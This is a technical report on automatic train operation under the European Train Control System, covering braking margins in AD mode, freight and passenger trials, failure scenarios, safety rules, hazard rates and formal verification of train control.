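- ETCS no longer sounds the over-speed signal or the warning before an intervention.
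- It also omits the sound that announces a change in speed supervision.

The limits before the EBI give a driver time to react. A computer does not need that time, so it can brake later. In the worked example, a driver at 160 km/h sees the indication 2,288 m before the supervised location, and the EBI is at 1,710 m. If the driving function keeps a 2-second margin before the EBI, it can start braking at 1,799 m, 11 seconds after the indication. Where trains run every three minutes, 11 seconds is about 6% of the interval. The railway gets the full benefit only if a following train would otherwise have had to brake because its authority was extended late.

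AD mode also lets a train stop closer to the end of its authority. The table shows how close to the supervised location the example train can stop without reaching each limit if it brakes at a steady 0.5 m/s². The distances assume no release speed and omit errors in speed and position, which would lengthen all three.

| Limit the train must not reach | Closest stop |
|---|---|
| Permitted speed | 71 m |
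| Warning | 43 m |
| EBI | 22 m |

A driver can stop closer than 71 m by braking harder at first and approaching slowly, but that takes longer. The difference matters most where the end of the platform is close to the signal. At an ordinary station stop with a clear line ahead, AD mode changes little, because the train brakes for the platform and ETCS does not need to intervene.

*Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment* (Aoun, Sehic and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of ATO on a busy Dutch corridor from Schiphol through Amsterdam to Lelystad, and on Sweden's Southern Main Line. Running times fell and trains used less of the line's capacity, especially stopping and commuter trains in dense traffic. Time allowances between trains could also be smaller. Much of this probably comes from automatic trains all driving in much the same way, a benefit that would remain even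 if ATO had to respect the permitted speed.

AD mode removes the service brake intervention, which in ERA's sample run comes 88 m before the emergency brake and can slow the train enough to prevent an emergency stop. If the driving function brakes too late in AD mode, ETCS applies the emergency brake directly. This does not weaken the protection, but it makes ATO's mistakes more disruptive. If later braking saved 4 seconds on each approach and an emergency stop delayed the train by five minutes, one stop would cancel the time saved on 75 approaches.

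This gives suppliers a reason to keep a margin below the limit, and the right margin depends on how accurately the driving function controls the train. A modern electric passenger train responds quickly and predictably, so a small margin may be enough. A freight train with air brakes needs a larger one and is also harder to control automatically.

### The ARCC freight tests

DB Cargo, the freight company of the German railway, led the Automated Rail Cargo Consortium (ARCC), which tested semi-automatic driving with a heavy freight train in Switzerland. *Documentation and evaluation of GoA2 freight demonstrator test results* (Köstlbacher, Jacob and Kahl, 2021) describes the runs between Sion and Sierre, on a line with ETCS level 2. The train had one locomotive and 14 wagons full of gravel, weighed 1,274 tonnes and was 240 m long. Köstlbacher and colleagues call this the simplest configuration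 for automatic freight control, and expect that a mixed train with some tank wagons would have been harder.

Alstom, AŽD, Hitachi and Siemens each supplied a driving function, and all four functions connected to the same locomotive and trackside equipment. The driving functions followed a draft ATO specification from August 2018. The locomotive's ETCS unit followed an older version of the ETCS specification that did not cover ATO, so Siemens built an adapter to translate between the unit and the driving functions.

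During the project, test drivers intervened 110 times and ETCS applied the emergency brakes seven times. The team had planned to make ATO violate the braking curve in one test and dropped the test because it might obstruct other trains, but violations occurred without it. Köstlbacher and colleagues conclude that ATO could not always keep the train within the permitted speed.

The drivers had several reasons to take over:

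- ATO sometimes used more electric braking force than the operating rules allow. In points, this can derail a train.
- After starting on a slope, the train rolled backwards.
- In some runs the train stopped too early before the end of its authority, and ATO then accelerated again towards it.
- One driving function switched power on and off in short bursts, which produced a sawtooth speed curve. Such jerks along the length of a train can pull it apart.

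Speed and distance supervision would not have caught the excessive braking force or the bursts of power. A later section covers such hazards. The test drivers could also stop or delay a test to keep it from disrupting the commercial timetable, so some of the 110 interventions may have had little to do with the quality of the control.

The count does not give a failure rate for a finished product either, because the suppliers changed their control settings during the tests, first with the locomotive alone and then with the full train. Köstlbacher and colleagues regard this tuning as a problem in itself. In regular service, nobody can recalibrate the driving function for every new set of wagons, and the rolling resistance of each wagon is unknown.

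The team also measured how far the train stopped from the planned point, using the positions that the ATO equipment reported. AFB in the table is the locomotive's existing automatic speed control, which holds a speed chosen by the driver.

| Configuration | Mean stopping error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ATO, locomotive alone | 26.3 m | 49.1 m |
| ATO, full train | 45.6 m | 109.7 m |
| AFB, full train | 20 m | 5 m |

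The wide spread matters more than the mean. Aiming 45 m further on would correct a driving function that reliably stopped 45 m short, but it would not reduce a standard deviation of 110 m. The comparison with AFB is not quite fair to ATO, because with AFB the driver decides when to slow down and where to stop, but it does suggest that this train could be controlled well. Köstlbacher and colleagues recommend keeping the locomotive's own controller and letting ATO send it the desired speed, so that suppliers do not have to recreate decades of tuning.

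The driving function could not measure whether the wagon brakes had released, so the team made it wait 30 seconds before applying power. It also had to engage with the brake handle released, which caused the rolling back on slopes. The 2023 specification that ERA and the industry later agreed gives a release time for each kind of train and recommends that ATO start applying power before it releases the brake on a steep climb. It also includes the limits on electric braking force, and the Segment Profile can now mark areas where lower limits apply. Most of this is advice, not a strict requirement, and the ARCC results do not show how well it works.

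### Later trials

The results for passenger trains look much better. Railway Gazette reports a demonstration by Siemens Mobility and the Finnish operator VR on 19 km of track between Juurikorpi and Hamina. An electric passenger train from the Helsinki area ran automatically under ETCS level 2, with a driver in the cab, and braked from 100 km/h to stop within 300 to 800 mm of the target. Railway News' *Siemens Mobility Completes GoA2 ETCS Stops with High Accuracy in Finland* (2026) gives the same range.

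These stops are about a hundred times more accurate than the ARCC freight train's average, though the two results do not measure the same thing. A supplier's demonstration with one type of train shows what the equipment can achieve, whereas the ARCC figures include early runs in which suppliers were still learning how the train behaved. The train in the Finnish test was also easier to stop accurately, because a short electric unit can brake with its motors and does not have to wait for air pressure to change along a line of wagons.

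Endurance tests are more informative about everyday use. The Spanish manufacturer CAF says it tested GoA2 driving across the whole Dutch network, under ETCS, the national ATB system or a combination of the two, to assess energy use, punctuality and capacity. This is the supplier's own account. Counts of ETCS interventions like those from ARCC are hard to find for recent trials, but a railway would need them to decide how close to the EBI its trains should run. The number of emergency stops per thousand hours would show whether a driving function's margin is large enough on wet rails and with worn brakes, whereas stopping accuracy shows how well it controls the last few metres.

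## What happens when the driving function fails

ETCS measures the train's position and speed and commands the emergency brake when the train reaches the emergency brake intervention (EBI) limit. It does not check whether ATO is working properly, so a fault that takes the train to that limit leads to an emergency stop, but ETCS does not react to a fault that keeps speed and distance within the limits.

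A safety case cannot assume that ATO fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, so a railway with a large fleet has to expect such failures. The examples below use the train from the earlier worked example, on level track with an assured deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a 5-second delay before full braking and a 4 km/h allowance for speed error. They leave out position error.

### Full power towards the end of authority

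Suppose the train is running at 100 km/h on a line with a 160 km/h limit, and the supervised location is 2,000 m ahead. A fault then makes the driving function request full power, and the train accelerates at 0.3 m/s².

1. At a steady 100 km/h, ETCS would command the emergency brake about 740 m before the supervised location. As the train gains speed, that point moves back towards it.
2. After 25 seconds the train is doing 127 km/h and is 1,210 m from the supervised location. It has reached the EBI, and ETCS commands the emergency brake. No warning sounds first, because AD mode suppresses it.
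3. The train cuts the power to the motors, even if ATO is still requesting it.
4. ETCS leaves AD mode. ATO changes to a state called "not available", in which it may not request power or braking.

If the brakes perform only as well as ETCS assumes, and the motors pull throughout the 5-second delay, the train stops about 60 m before the supervised location. If the brakes achieve 1.0 m/s², the train stops about 350 m before that location.

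Step 3 matters as much as the braking curve. If the motors kept pulling, the train would slow at 0.4 m/s² instead of 0.7 and stop about 660 m beyond the supervised location, even though ETCS had acted at the right moment. It would probably run even further, because electric motors pull harder at low speed.

The driver has 25 seconds to notice the acceleration and brake. ERA requires ATO to disengage when the driver moves the brake handle. If the driver moves the handle to apply power instead, ATO stays in control and a warning sounds. A driver who wants to accelerate must first brake or select "ATO Disengage".

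After the emergency stop, only the driver can engage ATO again. ERA's conditions for doing so include closed doors, a valid movement authority and consistent data, but not a diagnosis of the fault. Self-tests are optional, so a defective unit could meet all the conditions and request full power again. The train operator's rules therefore need to state whether a driver may re-engage ATO after an ETCS intervention.

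### A missing brake request

When the train is running at a steady 160 km/h, the driving function should start braking 1,799 m before the supervised location to keep its 2-second margin before the EBI. If it fails to request braking, the driver has only 2 seconds to notice that the train is not slowing before ETCS commands the emergency brake at 1,710 m. The train then stops about 80 m before the supervised location if the brakes are as weak as ETCS assumes, and about 500 m before it if they achieve 1.0 m/s².

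In this example the ATO computer keeps running and exchanging messages, so the other systems have no sign of a fault until the train reaches the limit. A crashed computer is easier to detect because ATO normally sends ETCS a message every 100 milliseconds. If none arrives for a second, ETCS shows "ATO Failure", sounds a warning for 5 seconds and leaves AD mode. The service brake intervention and the warnings described earlier then work again, and the driver takes over.

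In AD mode, a train may properly run above the permitted speed as it approaches the EBI. If ATO crashes at that point, ETCS returns to full supervision with the train already over the limits for manual driving, and it may apply the service brake at once. If ATO crashes well before the braking point, the driver gets the usual prompts.

ERA treats a failed ATO unit differently from a working unit that has lost something it needs, such as track data. For the first 5 seconds after the loss, the working unit may brake but not request power, and it resumes normal driving if the loss is fixed within that time. After that, it applies the full service brake until the train stops or the driver takes over, even if the loss has since been fixed. A failed unit sends no requests, so the train rolls on until the driver or ETCS brakes it. This makes sense because a failed unit can't be relied on to stop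 the train.

The train's own computers also have to handle the loss of messages. UNISIG's *ATO-OB / Rolling Stock FFFIS Application Layer* (2023), known as SUBSET-139, covers the link between ATO and the train's traction, brakes and doors. ATO sends requests every 50 milliseconds, and the link counts as lost after 250 milliseconds without a valid message. UNISIG requires both ends to detect the loss, but its communication rules prescribe a reaction only for ATO, which must go into its failure state. If the train kept acting on a last request for full power, a lost connection would lead to the same situation as in the previous example. The train builder has to make sure that the train stops acting on the last request once the link is lost.

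When ATO requests braking and the train does not respond, a partial remedy exists for trains hauled by a locomotive. If the train does not confirm that the motors are braking, ATO must use the air brakes instead.

### Wrong track data

ATO and ETCS receive their track data separately, so an error in an ATO Segment Profile or Journey Profile does not alter the ETCS movement authority or EBI. The consequences depend on which item is wrong.

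| Error in the ATO data | What the train does | Does ETCS intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit too high | Brakes for the lower limit that ETCS sends to ATO | Only if ATO brakes too late |
| Speed limit too low | Runs slowly and arrives late | No |
| Route differs from the one set | ATO detects an unexpected balise group and disengages | No |
| Platform stop in the wrong place | Stops in the wrong place | Only if the train reaches an ETCS limit |
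| Restriction missing that only ATO should have received | Runs at the higher ETCS limit | No |

The first error is mostly harmless because ATO predicts the EBI from ETCS data, not from its own. However, ATO takes the platform's position from the Segment Profile. If the stored stopping point is 60 m too far along, the train can overshoot by the same distance, leaving some doors beyond the platform. Because the stop is accurate according to ATO's data, ATO then sends the command to open the doors on trains with automatic doors. ERA relies on a separate safe system to release the doors, which a later section covers.

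If the route is wrong, the balise check described earlier fails and the train stops without ETCS intervening. At 160 km/h the train coasts for about 220 m in the first 5 seconds. If the service brake then slows it at 0.8 m/s², it needs about another 1,230 m to stop. Unless the driver takes over, the train stops on the open line, and ATO cannot engage again until the data match.

ATO also checks that the profiles are consistent. For example, positions must be in ascending order, times must increase, and each segment must have the version number listed in the Journey Profile. These checks catch damaged or outdated files, but they would not catch an 80 km/h curve limit entered as 160.

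The last row of the table is the most worrying. ERA requires the Journey Profile to repeat the temporary speed restrictions in ETCS, and allows the infrastructure manager or train operator to add others for operational reasons, which ETCS does not enforce. If someone uses one of these to protect a weak bridge or a track gang, people's safety depends on unrated data and software. Any restriction that matters for safety therefore has to be in ETCS as well.

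### Rules for the train builder and the infrastructure manager

In all three examples, some of the rules that limit the damage apply to ATO itself, and a faulty ATO unit may break them. Others apply to equipment or organisations outside ATO.

| Rule | Who has to fulfil it | Does it still protect if ATO is faulty? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake commands from the driver or an onboard safety system override ATO | Train builder | Yes |
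| ATO cannot apply traction while the emergency brake is on | Train builder | Yes |
| The driver's brake handle disengages ATO | ATO supplier | Not reliably, but the driver's brake command still has priority |
| ATO may not command the emergency brake | ATO supplier | Not reliably, but a breach causes an unnecessary stop |
| ATO and ETCS track data must agree | Infrastructure manager | It prevents errors in the data, not in the software |

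The two rules for the train builder and the one for the infrastructure manager are exported constraints. ERA exports further constraints to make the data usable and keep the driver in charge. The control centre must synchronise its clock with an external time source, the infrastructure manager must supply two Segment Profiles where the data differ by direction, and the driver's door commands must always override those from ATO.

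ATO is not allowed to command the emergency brake. ERA gives no reason for this ban, but it keeps equipment without a safety rating out of the circuit on which ETCS depends. ATO also does not need the emergency brake for ordinary driving.

The ban on traction applies only when the emergency brake is on, so the hill starts described earlier are still possible. UNISIG allows ATO to request power while the service brake is on, and the train's computers allow or block it. A simple interlock that cut power whenever any brake was on would be easier to certify but would make hill starts harder.

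UNISIG's SUBSET-139 also gives every project that uses the interface a much broader duty to take the measures needed to control the risk of an incident while ATO is operating. This leaves the project to find hazards that the specification does not name, and it can leave responsibilities unclear. When the ARCC freight tests described earlier ended, the partners still had to clarify which control responsibilities belong to traffic management, ATO, ETCS, the train's computer network and the vehicle itself, according to DB Cargo's *Shift2Rail IP 5 ARCC Demonstrator data*.

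### Independence of ATO and ETCS

The safety argument relies on ATO faults leaving ETCS intact. If ATO failed dangerously 10⁻⁵ times per hour and one in 10,000 of those faults also disabled ETCS, the two would fail together 10⁻⁹ times per hour. That alone would equal the whole rate that the European Commission tolerates for dangerous random failures of the onboard ETCS equipment. No practical test could show directly that the proportion is smaller than one in 10,000, so the evidence has to come from the design.

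The standards therefore concentrate on how one system could disturb another. EN 50126 lets designers divide a safety requirement between systems only if the systems are sufficiently independent, which means looking for single causes that could defeat both. EN 50129 requires the safety case to consider physical influences, such as a shared power supply, heat or electrical interference, and functional ones, such as wrong or late data. Designers may connect an unrated function to a SIL 4 function if they can show that the unrated function does not interfere with the SIL 4 one. Otherwise they must develop the unrated function to SIL 4 too. EN 50129 also requires the safety case to list the conditions that users of the equipment must fulfil, and a project can record duties such as ERA's exported constraints there.

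The interface between ATO and ETCS helps keep them independent because ATO sends little over it. In ERA's *ATO-OB / ETCS-OB FFFIS Application Layer* (2023), messages from ATO contain a request for AD mode, items for the driver's display, and text and values for data entry. None contains a speed limit, a position or a braking figure for ETCS to use. The request for AD mode is a single bit, and a false request could at worst remove the warnings and the service brake intervention, since ETCS still enforces the EBI in AD mode.

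The captions that ATO sends to ETCS are a less obvious risk. They vary in length, and ATO sends each length as a number. If the ETCS software used a wrong length without checking it, it could read or write the wrong part of its memory, a common type of programming error. ETCS has to reject malformed messages, and its supplier has to show that it does so for any input, including input a correctly working ATO unit would never send.

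ATO's two onboard interfaces may share one physical cable, and a railway may put ETCS on the same network. A faulty unit that floods the network could then delay other messages. This should not prevent a stop, because ETCS normally commands the emergency brake through separate wiring that applies the brake when the current is interrupted. Both ATO interfaces use checksums, which detect corruption in transit but not a value that was already wrong when the sender calculated the checksum.

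ATO takes its position from ETCS, so if ETCS underestimates the distance travelled, ATO makes the same mistake. The ETCS safety case never relied on ATO's estimate, so this does not weaken ETCS, but ATO cannot catch the error as a driver might by noticing that a landmark has gone by too soon. ATO can also disturb the distance measurement by braking so hard on wet rails that the wheels slide. ETCS suppliers already have to allow for this because human drivers make wheels slide too.

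The two systems also share the train data. If the driver enters a brake percentage that is too high, ATO calculates its braking for stronger brakes than the train has, and ETCS sets the EBI too close to the supervised location. The next section covers errors of this kind inside ETCS.

ATO uses the service brake and ETCS the emergency brake, but the two brakes share many of the same discs, pads and air cylinders. On a long descent, repeated or continuous braking can overheat the brakes or use up the compressed air. ERA notes that ATO may need to adjust its braking on steep slopes to prevent this. It lists this among what it calls acts of driver craftsmanship, which ATO suppliers "should" consider, so the advice is weaker than a requirement. Brake systems have their own protection against running out of air, and railways already depended on drivers to handle descents properly, but an unrated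 function could still weaken the brake on which ETCS depends.

### Cyber security of the trackside link

The radio link that carries Journey Profiles and Segment Profiles has no safety rating either. According to UNISIG's *ATO-OB / ATO-TS Interface Specification Transport and Security Layers* (2023), known as SUBSET-148, both ends of the link count as SIL 0 and ETCS guarantees safety. If the radio fails, the train can continue with the data it has stored.

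UNISIG nevertheless requires protection against cyber attacks. Failure rates do not account for an attacker, who can choose the worst moment and send the same false data to many trains at once. A forged Journey Profile could make trains skip stations, hold them at platforms or command ATO to open the doors on the wrong side. It could not extend a movement authority, because authorities come through ETCS. ATO rejects messages with the wrong train number or an old timestamp, but these checks catch messages sent to the wrong train, and an attacker could probably find out the correct values.

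SUBSET-148 leaves the protection to UNISIG's *ERTMS End-to-End Security* (SUBSET-146, 2023). Europe's Rail's *SP SEC Migration Guideline* (2026) describes this as a Transport Layer Security (TLS) layer for both ETCS and ATO. TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, encrypts messages and lets each end verify the other's identity. Europe's Rail's *Secure Communication Specification* (2026) includes requirements for TLS with digital certificates, which have to be issued, renewed and withdrawn for every train and control centre.

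With a shared security layer, suppliers have one design to review and update, but a flaw in it could expose both the ATO and ETCS links. ETCS radio messages also carry an authentication code calculated with ETCS's own keys, so an attacker who broke TLS could send false ATO data more easily than a false movement authority.

TLS also cannot help if the attacker controls the ATO trackside computer, because that computer would send the false data over a properly authenticated connection. TLS does not prevent jamming either. SUBSET-148 allows ATO to share the radio with other users. On a level 2 line, ETCS also needs radio to extend movement authorities, so excessive ATO traffic could delay them if the railway does not reserve capacity for ETCS. Trains would then brake while waiting for their authorities, which is safe but could stop a busy line.

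### Faults that cause delays and faults that reach safety

Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) covers designs for higher grades of automation. It states that failures of the ATO modules can lead to accidents with multiple fatalities, then takes into account the safety barriers around them, including independent train protection. Whether a fault is dangerous therefore depends on whether a working barrier covers it when it occurs.

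If ATO fails to request braking, ETCS still stops the train short of the supervised location, although the train stops hard and runs late, passengers may fall, and trains behind it have to wait. Brake exhaustion, however, weakens the emergency brake that ETCS relies on. Suppose ATO has used the brakes so badly on a descent that the emergency brake can achieve only 0.4 m/s² on the level stretch at the bottom. If ETCS then commands emergency braking from 160 km/h, 1,710 m before the supervised location, the train stops about 980 m beyond it. The train's speed may have been correct until ETCS intervened.

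A fault that causes emergency stops is also easier to find than one that overuses the brakes. An emergency stop delays the train, so staff have a reason to look for the cause. Overusing the brakes may cause no delay for months. To find that fault, the operator would have to monitor brake temperatures, air pressure and wear as well as the number of ETCS interventions.

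## What ETCS guarantees and on what conditions

ETCS guarantees that a train will exceed its safe speed or distance no more often than a very low stated rate, provided that the data ETCS receives are correct and the train brakes at least as well as the calculation assumes. The rate covers failures of the ETCS equipment but not wrong data, weak brakes or slippery rails, which the railway has to control by other means.

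### The hazard and its tolerable rate

UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (SUBSET-091, 2023) defines the ETCS Core Hazard, the event that ETCS must prevent, as "Exceedance of the safe speed or distance as advised to ETCS."

The last four words limit the guarantee. Suppose the safe speed on a curve is 80 km/h, but the track data give 160 km/h. A train that takes the curve at 150 km/h may derail, yet the Core Hazard has not occurred, because ETCS has correctly enforced the limit it received.

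The two tolerable rates of 10⁻⁹ per hour given earlier apply to this hazard. The trackside rate covers all the equipment that a train meets on a one-hour reference journey. A third of each rate covers message transmission between track and train, so onboard equipment, trackside equipment and transmission each have an equal share of the total.

| Part of ETCS | Main equipment | Tolerable rate per hour |
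|---|---|---|
| Onboard functions | Braking calculation, speed and distance measurement, driver's display, brake command | 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Transmission | Balises, radio and their receivers, on the train and beside the track | 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Trackside functions | Radio Block Centre in level 2, or the unit that feeds signal states to the balises in level 1 | 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

For the fleet in the earlier example, which runs 20 million train-hours a year, the total comes to one dangerous failure every 25 years.

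Some parts are allowed to fail much more often than this because another feature catches the failure. The onboard equipment is allowed to miss a group of balises up to 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a hundred times the rate allowed for all the onboard equipment together. ETCS normally tells the train where to expect the next group, and the train reacts if the group does not appear. The train may not be told where to expect balises that announce a temporary speed restriction, so UNISIG requires at least two groups of them before the restricted area, with at least two balises in each.

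The onboard rate is a minimum for every train in Europe. The trackside rate is only a reference, and a railway may use less reliable trackside equipment if its risk assessment shows that this is safe enough for the service. Two lines that comply with the European rules can therefore give different levels of protection.

UNISIG also defines an Auxiliary Hazard, for situations in which ETCS has no information on the safe speed and distance and can only inform the driver. The tolerable rates are much higher than for the Core Hazard. For instance, ETCS may show the driver a false train speed 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. UNISIG assumes that trains spend less than 20% of their time in modes without supervision of safe speed and distance. ATO cannot drive in those modes, so the Core Hazard is the one that matters for automatic driving.

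### The premises and who answers for them

UNISIG writes that ETCS is "crucially dependent" on the integrity of the information it receives from outside. UNISIG lists the outside processes and systems but does not name the companies responsible for them, so the middle column below follows the usual European division between train operators and infrastructure managers.

| Premise | Who answers for it | What UNISIG requires or assumes |
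|---|---|---|
| Train data, such as length and brake percentage, are correct | Train operator, including the driver who enters them | Preparation of a quality "appropriate to the required safety level" |
| Track data, such as gradients and speed limits, are correct | Infrastructure manager | The same wording |
| The interlocking and train detection report the true state of the line | Infrastructure manager | Nothing, because national signalling is outside the analysis |
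| The train is complete, where the trackside relies on the train to confirm this | Train operator | Information from a source rated at least SIL 2 |
| The brakes perform as assumed | Train operator | ETCS only has to issue the command |
| The rails give the assumed grip | Train operator for the wet-rail factor, infrastructure manager for its weighting and for slippery-rail reports | Trains need the slippery-rail setting less than 5% of the time |
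| Urgent radio messages arrive | Infrastructure manager | No target rate, but the project must add protection where necessary |
| Attackers do not have the radio keys | Organisation that runs the system | Evidence that the keys stay secret |

The first two rows have no number, only a requirement that the preparation be good enough. UNISIG explains that someone must work out how critical each item of data is, examine the preparation process for threats to the data's accuracy, and reduce those threats to the required level.

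This is hard to do where people type in the data. UNISIG's reference journey on a conventional line includes four train data entries per hour, and its analysis assumes that a driver gets a simple, trained action wrong once in 1,000 times. If that figure held for data entry, a driver would make one mistake every 250 hours. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, because they were small, erred on the safe side, or were noticed when the driver confirmed the entry. But if only one in four million were dangerous and went unnoticed, data entry alone would produce dangerous errors at the full rate UNISIG allows for the onboard equipment.

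A data entry that overstates the train's braking performance has the same effect as weak brakes, and it also misleads ATO. ETCS then enforces the wrong EBI with SIL 4 reliability.

The guarantee also assumes a reference journey on which a conventional train averages 80 km/h and never runs more than 2.5 km between balise groups. When a real line differs significantly, the railway may miss the target even if all its equipment meets the requirements. In that case, UNISIG asks for a separate analysis of the difference.

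The targets also assume that suppliers have followed the ETCS specifications, and they are only useful if the specifications are right. European law allows for the possibility that they are wrong, since a recital published on EUR-Lex gives ERA the task of helping to correct errors in the ERTMS specifications.

### How much the quality of the driving function matters

The quality of the driving function affects safety in some ETCS failures and has almost no effect in others, even if a working ETCS stops the train whatever ATO does.

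Take a fault that leaves ETCS unable to command the emergency brake. Nothing happens until the driving function, or a driver, tries to take the train past its limit. Let λ be the rate of such faults per hour, T the number of hours before someone discovers the fault, and D the number of unsafe commands per hour. If the faults and the commands are independent of each other, trains pass their limits unprotected at a rate of

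λ × (1 − e^(−D × T))

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one unsafe command occurs while the fault is present. It cannot exceed 1, so the rate cannot exceed λ. The table is based on a λ of 10⁻⁹ and the assumption that a test finds the fault after 10 hours. The last column is for the fleet with 20 million train-hours a year.

| Unsafe commands | Chance of one during the fault | Unprotected events per hour | Average time between events in the fleet |
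|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 0.01% | 10⁻¹³ | 500,000 years |
| One in 100 hours | 10% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 500 years |
| One in 10 hours | 63% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 80 years |
| One an hour | Almost 100% | 10⁻⁹ | 50 years |

A terrible driving function is thus 10,000 times more dangerous than a very good one, but even it stays within the tolerable rate. Because the driving function has no safety rating, the safety case should assume the bottom row. The railway will probably do much better in practice, but it cannot claim credit for that in the safety case.

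Human drivers are somewhere in the middle of the table. UNISIG's reference journey has 25 stations or other stopping points per hour. A driver who failed to brake for one in 1,000 of them would need ETCS to intervene once every 40 hours. An ATO unit that needs it less often than that makes the railway safer than before with respect to this type of fault. Railways can measure D directly by counting ETCS interventions during automatic driving. The count will be a little too high, because ETCS also stops some trains that would have stopped anyway.

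The formula does not hold when the ETCS fault itself produces the unsafe command. Suppose the Radio Block Centre wrongly extends a movement authority into an occupied section. The driving function plans its speed from the data that ETCS sends, so even a perfect one will drive the train into that section. The chance in the second column is then close to 100%. A driver might notice that something is wrong. UNISIG assumes that drivers miss an obvious contradiction between ETCS and their expectations one time in 100, and miss one that is less obvious but still clear to an attentive driver one time in 10. At GoA2 a driver is still in the cab to make this check, but may be slower to act when only watching than when driving.

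The ETCS failure rate also sets no upper limit on accidents in which ETCS works but the brakes are weaker than it assumes. Every emergency stop near the limit depends on that assumption. An infrastructure manager can choose a confidence level that accepts a one in 10,000 chance of weaker brakes. With one such stop every 100 hours, braking would fall short of the assumption 10⁻⁶ times per hour, a thousand times the rate allowed for dangerous failures of the onboard equipment. With the strictest confidence level, one in a billion, the rate would be 10⁻¹¹ per hour. Most of the shortfalls would be small, and the allowances for speed and position errors would often absorb them, but the risk still grows in proportion to the number of unsafe commands. A railway that chooses a looser confidence level to gain capacity is also relying on emergency stops being rare, so its safety argument depends partly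 on the quality of the driving function.

### Slippery rails

Independence is least plausible when the rails are slippery. Poor grip weakens both the service brake and the emergency brake, so the train is more likely to reach the EBI when the emergency brake is less effective.

In the earlier example, a train is running at 160 km/h on level track, and ETCS commands the emergency brake 1,710 m before the supervised location. The calculation assumes a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² after a 5-second delay. The table shows where the train stops if the brakes perform differently. The right-hand column assumes that the speed reading is 4 km/h too low, the largest error the calculation allows for.

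| Deceleration achieved | True speed 160 km/h | True speed 164 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s² | 500 m before the supervised location | 440 m before |
| 0.7 m/s² | 80 m before | At the supervised location |
| 0.6 m/s² | 160 m beyond | 250 m beyond |
| 0.5 m/s² | 490 m beyond | 590 m beyond |

At 0.5 m/s², the train passes the supervised location at 80 to 90 km/h. ETCS fulfils its function in every row, because it commands the brake at the right place and UNISIG counts the braking system as outside ETCS.

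The default slippery-rail setting would not help this train, because the calculation already assumes a deceleration of no more than 0.7 m/s². To stop the train in time at 0.5 m/s², ETCS would have to command the brake about 590 m earlier, so the infrastructure manager would need to set a lower cap. The setting also depends on someone knowing that the rails are slippery. Where the driver applies it, UNISIG allows ETCS to lose the request once in 50,000 hours (2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour), which is no better than the rate for equipment without a safety rating.

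The driving function can make a large difference here. Suppose a driver begins braking as soon as the indication appears, 2,288 m before the supervised location. If the service brake also takes 5 seconds to act and the rails allow a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², the train stops about 90 m short of the location. A reaction time of 2 seconds would use up that margin. An ATO unit that brakes 2 seconds before the EBI would start braking only 1,799 m before the location. With the same brake delay and rail conditions, the train stops about 400 m beyond it. The emergency brake does not help, because the train is already using all the available grip.

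Late braking is one of the advantages of AD mode, and it does not reduce safety on dry rails. On slippery rails, it uses up distance that a cautious driver would have kept as a margin. ATO allows for slippery rails reported in the Journey Profile, but that information has no safety rating and may be missing or out of date. A supplier could also program the driving function to widen its margin when it detects wheel slide. No safety rule requires this, although it might improve safety on slippery rails more than making ETCS even more reliable would.

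### Formal proofs

Computer scientists have proved mathematically that trains controlled as in ETCS stay within their movement authorities. These proofs cover every case their models allow, not only the cases tested. *European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) presents one of the best-known models, with proofs checked in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical movement.

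Their model repeats three steps:

1. A speed controller chooses an acceleration. Below the recommended speed it may choose anything between full braking and full power, and above it anything between full braking and zero.
2. The protection function checks the distance to the end of the authority. If the distance is too short, or an emergency message has arrived, the function replaces the chosen acceleration with full braking.
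3. The train moves according to the laws of motion for at most a fixed time ε, and then the cycle starts again.

This has the same structure as ATO under ETCS. The proof does not depend on how the speed controller chooses, so it covers poor and faulty controllers as well as good ones. Within the model, the quality of the driving function is therefore irrelevant to safety.

For a train that has to stop at the end of its authority, the distance at which braking must begin is at least

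(v + a × ε)² / 2b + v × ε + ½ × a × ε²

where v is the speed, a the greatest acceleration and b the braking deceleration. Platzer's lecture slides, *ETCS Verification*, give the same condition with the square multiplied out. It has the same form as the EBI formula, with the control cycle ε in place of the brake build-up time. At 164 km/h, with b at 0.7 m/s², a at 0.3 m/s² and a cycle of 0.2 seconds, the cycle adds about 13 m to the braking distance.

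Platzer and Quesel took their basic model from the official specification and found it unsafe until they added constraints like this one, which the specification did not state. They used an early version of the specification, from before the railways agreed on a common braking calculation.

Platzer and Quesel also show that trains can never collide if every train stays within its authority and no two authorities overlap. This lets them check one train at a time, however many are on the line. The result depends on the Radio Block Centre never issuing overlapping authorities, which requires it to know where the rear of each train is. Level crossing gates and points also have to work properly. Their proof of the train's movement does not cover these conditions.

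The simplest result in the series, on Symbolaris' page *Verified Train Control Systems*, shows most clearly how the guarantee depends on the brakes. If v² ≤ 2b(m − z) at the start, where v is the train's speed, b its braking deceleration, z its position and m the end of its authority, then the train never passes m. The theorem assumes the brakes can achieve b, so it does not apply to a train whose real brakes achieve less.

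Later work makes the physics more realistic. Platzer and Quesel extended their proofs to disturbances such as wind and friction. Symbolaris lists a 2017 proof that includes the build-up of air brake pressure on flat track. A 2022 proof adds slopes, curves and running resistance, using the US Federal Railroad Administration's model of freight trains. These two proofs concern American train control, but the physics is the same. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a 2025 paper on safety proofs for controllers that learn, lets the force from the track be unknown. The train in its example stays within its limit if the force stays within known bounds, changes gradually with position, and never pushes forward harder than the brakes can pull back.

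Industrial projects also make this assumption about brakes. CLEARSY's *System Level Formal Verification* describes a proof for line 7 of the New York subway, which uses a train control system other than ETCS. The proof assumes a known minimum braking on flat track under the worst brake failures and slip. It also relies on safe gradient data, since gradients can double the stopping distance.

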